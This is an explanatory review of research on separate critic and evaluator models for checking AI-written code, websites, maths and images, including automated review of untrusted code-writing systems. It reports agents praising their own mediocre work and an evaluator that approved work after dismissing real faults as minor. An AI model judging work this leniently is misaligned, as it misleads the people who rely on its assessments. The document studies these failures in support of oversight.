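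For websites, where quality is partly a matter of taste, the criteria were design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The developer gave the evaluator sample gradings so that its scores would be closer to the developer's. Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and even the first drafts were better than drafts written without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better first prompt, as in the concept-writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the developer often preferred a middle version to the last one.

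Anthropic gave the work and its evaluation to separate agents because its agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. But it warns that separation alone doesn't remove this leniency, because the evaluator is still a language model and tends to judge model-written work generously. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, argued that they were minor, and approved the work. Over several rounds, the developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt.

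According to Anthropic, making a standalone evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. This is plausible, since the evaluator's prompt doesn't also have to produce good code. But Anthropic gives no measurements to support the claim and doesn't report how often the tuned evaluator rejected good work. A sceptical critic can still judge badly. For example, Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct answers in the olympiad trial.

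The main comparison used a single request for a game-making program. Opus 4.5 working alone produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, with some odd physics and a wall the player couldn't get past. It cost more than 20 times as much. But the full system also had a planner, which turned the request into 16 features, and the developer who had tuned the evaluator judged both results. To measure the effect of separating the evaluator, Anthropic would have had to give a single agent the same specification, browser tool, criteria and budget, and have it test its own work.

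A later version used Claude Opus 4.6, dropped the stages and moved the evaluation to the end. It built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a recording button that didn't record, though it couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and fewer tasks met that condition with Opus 4.6.

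### A reviewer from another company

Rubber Duck, a critic in GitHub's command-line coding agent Copilot CLI, relies more directly on using separate models to do the work and review it. When GitHub introduced it in April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 to review the work of Claude models. In May, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions that use a GPT model and made GPT-5.5 available as the critic for Claude sessions.

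The main agent can ask for a review after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, and after writing tests but before running them. It can also ask when it gets stuck, and the user can request a review at any time. GitHub expects the largest benefit at the planning stage, before other work depends on a bad decision.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the whole codebase but can't edit it. It sorts problems by severity and suggests a fix for each. It is told to ignore style, formatting and naming, which should reduce trivial complaints. The main agent decides which advice to follow, so a false alarm won't necessarily make good code worse.

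GitHub tested the critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub's announcement doesn't give the three scores or their margins of error, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If Opus solved 4 percentage points more problems than Sonnet, the critic added about 3 points, and if the difference was 12 points, it added about 9. GitHub also reports that Sonnet with the critic scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

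The examples show that the critic can find serious faults. In one, it found that a new scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In another, it found that three files still depended on a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. But GitHub reports no test in which Sonnet reviewed its own work in a new conversation at the same points, so the gain could come from having any review at all. GitHub also gives no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, which matters because the stronger model did best without a partner in the controlled programming trial of cross-model review.

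OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as one of several checks on code-writing systems that people can't assume are trustworthy. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer and the code writer are the same Codex model. The reviewer examines every proposed change inside the company, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, though these reactions don't show how many bugs it misses. It did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines, which suggests that a critic may gain a lot from more information even without a different model.

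### Training on errors with known answers

Researchers have also trained models specifically to correct or criticise drafts. In an early example, *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a second model, the corrector, to rewrite drafts directly instead of commenting on them. They sampled many outputs for each prompt and scored them with an outside measure. For maths, a generated program scored 1 if it printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. They paired worse outputs with better ones for the same prompt, favouring pairs with similar wording, and trained the corrector to turn the worse output into the better one. They then added the corrector's own outputs to the pool for further training.

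Adding a GPT-Neo 1.3B corrector to a GPT-Neo 1.3B generator raised accuracy on GSM8K from 8.57% to 21.26%. Accuracy reached 24.22% when the corrector rewrote only drafts known to be wrong, so needless corrections lowered accuracy by about 3 points. A single GPT-Neo 2.7B model, about the size of the two smaller models together, reached 19.5% after training on its own sampled solutions. Separation may have helped a little, but much of the gain probably came from training on more correct answers.

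OpenAI's CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, wrote comments on code for people to use. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write comments that would be rated highly. The contractors' ratings were more consistent when they knew where the bug was. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

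CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and more than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic. Both models started from the same weights, so CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT came from its training. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. A critic that makes more claims will find more real bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length, but they didn't know which balance would be best. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the reviews had fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own and were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone.

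The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique substantially lowered the score 24% of the time. Second raters without a critique did so for 6% of flawless-rated answers. The critic evidently found faults that people had missed, although reading a critique may also have influenced the raters. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either not real or not serious enough to lower the score substantially.

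### Rewarding a critic for the next draft

Human labels are expensive, so later work derived labels from correct answers instead. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, collected 76,321 critiques of maths solutions written by GPT-4o. For flawed solutions, GPT-4o was given a correct reference solution and often a hint about where the error was. The producer then revised each solution ten times using the critique, and the researchers kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct.

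A critic trained on this data raised the accuracy of a producer based on Llama-3-8B from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K, and from 17.2% to 24.3% on the harder MATH problems. A model trained to correct its own solutions without a critic reached 60.1% and 24.2%. The separate critic's lead was 3.2 points on GSM8K and 0.1 points on MATH, though it grew to 8.2 and 4.6 points with majority voting over five answers. But the critic had learned from GPT-4o's critiques, which were not in the self-correcting model's training data.

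The producer could also be trained to do almost as well without the critic. After the researchers trained it on correct answers it had reached using the critic's feedback, its accuracy on GSM8K was 75.5% alone and 75.8% with the critic. A separate critic may therefore be more useful while a producer is being trained than afterwards.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the labels came from running code. Producer and critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights. First, the critic learned to imitate critiques that the model had written with access to test results. Then, for each faulty or working draft, it wrote a group of new critiques without those results. The producer revised the draft once per critique, and each revision $y_i$ earned a reward $R(y_i)$ of 1 if it passed all tests and 0 otherwise.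 Training made each critique more or less likely according to

$$A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one critique in four leads to a passing program, its score is about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four fail, or all four succeed, the critic learns nothing from them.

This experiment compares several forms of feedback while keeping the producer the same. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

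| Feedback on the draft | Solved | Wrong drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Test results only | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained Qwen critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained Qwen critic with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o critic | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Qwen critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Qwen critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

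Using the same untrained model as the critic added only half a point. Either giving that critic test results or fully training it raised the gain to almost 4 points. Using GPT-4o as the critic added nearly 3 points, although GPT-4o is also a stronger programmer. The trained critic fixed about as many drafts as GPT-4o but broke fewer than half as many, so its advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms.

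The trained critic also helped when GPT-4o wrote the code, though less reliably. It raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, but on the newer LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained Qwen critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%). Training also had a side effect on LiveCodeBench, where 16.6% of the programs Qwen revised with the trained critic's help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first drafts.

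Rewarding a critic only for the final result can train it poorly. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), critics rewarded whenever the revised answer was right became too cautious and fixed few errors. Other critics received a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. These critics became too aggressive, which makes sense because they lost little reward by spoiling a right answer.

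The researchers fixed this by first rewarding the critic only for correctly judging whether the draft was right. In a second stage, they also rewarded it for successful revisions but kept part of the first reward. With Qwen2.5-7B as both producer and critic, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for a critic trained by the method of Xie and colleagues. The new critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the other critic.

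*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small trained critics can also help larger agents. Its critics were based on Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. In one example, an untrained critic recommended a test that the agent hadn't set up, and the agent eventually submitted a corrupted file. In another, a trained critic detected that the agent was repeating itself and suggested a different way to edit the file, which led to a correct patch. The examples involved different problems, so they only illustrate what better advice looks like.

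All these methods are harder to apply to political slant or an uneven job reference, because no test can show whether the revised text is right. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding feedback only if it identifies a real weakness, the producer follows it, and the targeted aspect improves. The critic therefore gets no credit for unrelated changes. But something still has to judge what counts as a weakness, and if that judge is biased, the critic can learn the bias.

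### Is the critic wrong, or can't the editor fix it?

A failed correction doesn't show whether the critic gave a bad instruction or the editor carried it out badly. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in image generation, where one model draws a picture, a critic examines it and writes an instruction, and an editor changes the picture.

Agarwal and colleagues used GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. An automatic detector checks each image against these requirements. If a prompt specifies four handbags and the detector finds two, a program can write the instruction to add two more. The researchers call these oracle instructions. They can't be used in practice, because they depend on the test's own results, but they show how well the editor could do if the critic made no mistakes.

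Let $S(I)$ be the score after editing with instructions $I$. With $I_C$ from the untrained critic, $I_{C'}$ from the trained one and $I^*$ from the oracle, the share of the instruction gap that training closes is

$$\frac{S(I_{C'})-S(I_C)}{S(I^*)-S(I_C)}.$$

The critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. For training, the researchers generated 1,530 images from prompts that weren't in the test and labelled them with the oracle. The table shows results on 2,212 images by Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, with the same editor each time. The score is the average accuracy over six kinds of task.

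| Source of the instruction | Score | Wrong images repaired | Right images spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 42.2% | – | – |
| Generic request to match the prompt | 49.9% | 246 | 63 |
| Untrained critic | 50.9% | 226 | 23 |
| Trained critic | 59.4% | 420 | 18 |
| Oracle | 64.3% | 512 | 0 |

Training the critic closed 8.5 points (63%) of the 13.4-point gap between the untrained critic and the oracle. The untrained critic repaired fewer images than a generic request sent for every image, and its only advantage was that it left alone more of the images that were already correct. When an image in a counting task had too few objects, the untrained critic's edit requests were to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times.

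The trained critic again closed 63% of the gap to the oracle on images whose objects had never appeared in its training. But on images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it closed only 27%, raising the score from 74.1% to 76.0%, compared with 81.2% for the oracle. With a different editor, it closed 74%. The critic therefore seems to have learned about objects in general, but also about the specific mistakes of the generator it trained on. A developer who replaces the generator may need to retrain the critic.

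Even with oracle instructions, the editor failed to repair 61% of the faulty images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It often did not add a missing object, or added it in the wrong place. With text, the critic has usually been the main limit, but in image generation even a perfect critic would leave more than half of the faulty images unrepaired.

#### What the detector misses

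The same detector supplied the trained critic's training labels and its main test, so the critic could have learned the detector's errors. To check, one person examined 40 repairs by each method without knowing which method had made them, and confirmed 80% of the untrained critic's repairs, 60% of the trained critic's and 70% of the oracle's. The difference between the two critics could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

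If these rates hold for all the repairs, the untrained critic made about 158 net corrections after subtracting the spoiled images, compared with 234 for the trained critic and 358 for the oracle. By that estimate, training closed 38% of the gap rather than 63%. A separate set of automatic judges scored the trained critic almost as high as the oracle. The trained critic is probably better than the untrained one, but the size of the improvement depends on who checks the images.

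The mix of training examples also affected how often the critic edited images that were already correct. About seven in eight training images needed an edit, and after a certain point, further training increased these false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore considered only versions that edited at most 10% of the correct images in a separate set, and chose the one with the best diagnoses.

The system also has to run two extra models, with 8 billion weights each, for every image. Redrawing a faulty image once fixed 16% of failures in a smaller sample, compared with 37% for editing with oracle instructions. On counting tasks, redrawing worked as well as editing. The researchers do not claim that correction beats a larger generator using the same amount of computation.

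### Evidence that catches errors without more false alarms

Giving a critic more evidence doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to decide whether patches by coding agents solved the reported problem. When the reviewers had structured but unchecked evidence about 154 patches by GPT-5.4, they caught more faulty patches but also rejected more good ones. The evidence could have merely made them more suspicious.

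When given results from the projects' official tests, five of six reviewers caught more faults and rejected fewer good patches on the 122 patches set aside for the final evaluation, and two classified every patch correctly. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. Because these test results nearly give the reviewer the answer, Guo and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how much evidence can help.

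Developers don't have official tests for a new patch, so Guo and colleagues also tried a sequence of checks that uses fewer resources. It first checks for errors the patch introduced, then runs newly generated tests that are known to fail on the old code. A model reviews only the cases these checks don't resolve, and most of the false rejections occurred in those cases.
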